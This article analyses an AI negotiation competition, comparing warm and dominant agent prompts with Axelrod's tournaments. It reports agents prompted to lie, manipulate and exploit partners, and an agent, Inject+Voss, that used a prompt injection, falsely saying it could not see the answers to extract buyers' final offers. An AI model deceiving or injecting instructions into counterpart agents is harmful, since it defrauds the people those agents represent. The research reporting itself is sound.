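An agent called The Art of the Deal scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its designer prompted it to lie, deceive and manipulate, and to use personal attacks if necessary. In the printed negotiation, it was selling the chair and asked for $150. The buyer, whose designer had named it Adaptive Tit-for-Tat Bot, offered $125. The seller called that too low and demanded $140. When the buyer lowered its offer to $120, the seller called this laughable and repeated its demand. The buyer then left to buy from the store.

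At $125, the seller would have gained $85 over the store's $40, but it gained nothing. MIT Sloan (2026), whose researchers led the competition, reports that this was typical. Other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, so it struggled to claim value.

Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt put building rapport above everything else, but also instructed it to start with an extreme price, never reveal its own alternative to a deal and exploit anything the partner let slip. It too asked $150 for the chair. It thanked the buyer, sympathised with its tight budget and asked about its plans for the chair, while lowering the price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a cushion included, which the buyer accepted. On price alone, Therapist 2.0 gained $86 and the buyer did $6 worse than it would have at the store.

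A third seller, Mr. Nice Guy, scored 95 for warmth but only 20 for dominance. It asked for $100. The buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and asked for a price closer to that, which would have meant paying more, but Mr. Nice Guy lowered its price to $90, then $85, then $80. It gained $40, half of the total to be divided.

The first two sellers opened at the same price, so the opening price does not explain why only one made a sale. They differed in tone, in how far they then lowered their price, and in the buyers they faced, so these examples can't separate the effect of warm language from that of making concessions.

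### Walking away as a sanction

Failure to agree, which negotiation researchers call an impasse, can make exploitation unprofitable much as retaliation does in a repeated game. A seller that demands too much loses the deal, just as a defector loses its partner's cooperation. These losses add up across partners in a tournament as they would across rounds in a repeated game. The average agent in the chair game gained about $28 per negotiation, including negotiations that ended without a deal. A ruthless agent that took $60 from every successful deal would need deals in at least 46% of its negotiations to match that average.

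However, walking away works in fewer cases. The buyer that refused to pay $140 saved $20 by going to the store, so it had reason to leave even if it didn't want to punish the seller. Had the seller demanded $110, leaving would have cost the buyer $10, and a self-interested buyer that would never deal with that seller again should have paid. In a repeated game, a player may accept such a loss to protect its later payoffs.

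The threat also depends on the other side's alternatives. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, notes that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other behaves coldly, so warmth may matter less in that case.

Partners must also notice that someone is exploiting them. An agent called Inject+Voss asked its partners to list their first, second and best final offers, and assured them that it could not see the answers. This is a prompt injection, a message that tricks a language model into following instructions against its own interests. In the published example, the buyer listed $120 as its final offer and Inject+Voss accepted, taking the entire $80. Inject+Voss finished second in the competition on value claimed. Its partners' satisfaction ratings were in the bottom 12%, which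 hurt its overall ranking but did not reduce the money it had claimed.

The agents followed fixed prompts throughout each round, but their designers could revise the prompts after seeing the preliminary results. The 157 designers who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. They did this after the table game, where warmth was associated with the largest increase in deals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure led entrants to prioritize dominance.

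### How far the comparison with Axelrod holds

In MIT Sloan's announcement, Michelle Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of Axelrod's nice strategies, which were never the first to defect. The comparison holds up well in one respect. In both contests, an agent could do better than individual partners and still finish with a poor average, because it lost too much when dealings broke down.

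But warmth is a way of speaking, and a warm agent can still make the first selfish move. Therapist 2.0 was among the warmest agents, yet it followed its instructions to open with an extreme demand, which is probably the closest thing a negotiation has to an opening defection.

A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also gives up points that only the partner's later moves can make up for, whereas a seller loses nothing by thanking a buyer. In the competition, warmth was associated with an increase in the agent's own earnings in the same negotiation, so even an agent that expected never to meet its partner again had reason to be warm.

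Like cooperation, warmth benefited the partner. In the table game, a 50-point increase in warmth was associated with about $6 more for the agent and $13.50 more for its partner. The partner gained more than the agent in all four games, so warmth would have looked like a weakness in a contest that ranked agents only by whether they outdid their partners.

The two contests differ most in what the agents could remember. Axelrod's programs played the same partner for many rounds and could respond to everything it had done. Vaccaro and colleagues state that they studied only one-off negotiations. Each agent received a single prompt containing its role, the scenario and its designer's advice, but no record of earlier negotiations, and it could not see its partner's nickname. When two agents met again with their roles reversed, neither could reward or punish the other's earlier behavior, and no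 agent could build a reputation.

Agents could still respond to each other within a negotiation, which took about ten messages for the chair and 20 for the rental contract, by matching a concession or withdrawing an offer. The buyer facing The Art of the Deal, for example, went back from $125 to $120. The warmth scores don't capture these responses because they cover the whole prompt and do not separate the first message from later replies. The competition therefore supports being friendly and willing to settle when the partner can leave, but it does not test whether a cooperative first move improves what follows.

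### Whether warmth caused the difference

The researchers did not assign warmth to agents at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones, or told their agents to settle sooner. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a stronger design in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance and observe how the results change. Such an experiment could also vary the first message while keeping later instructions the same, and let agents remember earlier deals.

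Friendliness may matter less with other models. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude models bargaining for both buyers and sellers. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others asked them to negotiate hard, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the choice of model mattered and these instructions barely did. Sellers using Opus, the stronger of two models, earned $2.68 more per item on average, in a market where the median price was $12. In the MIT competition, by contrast, all agents used the same model, and the researchers had told it to follow the agent designer's advice in everything.
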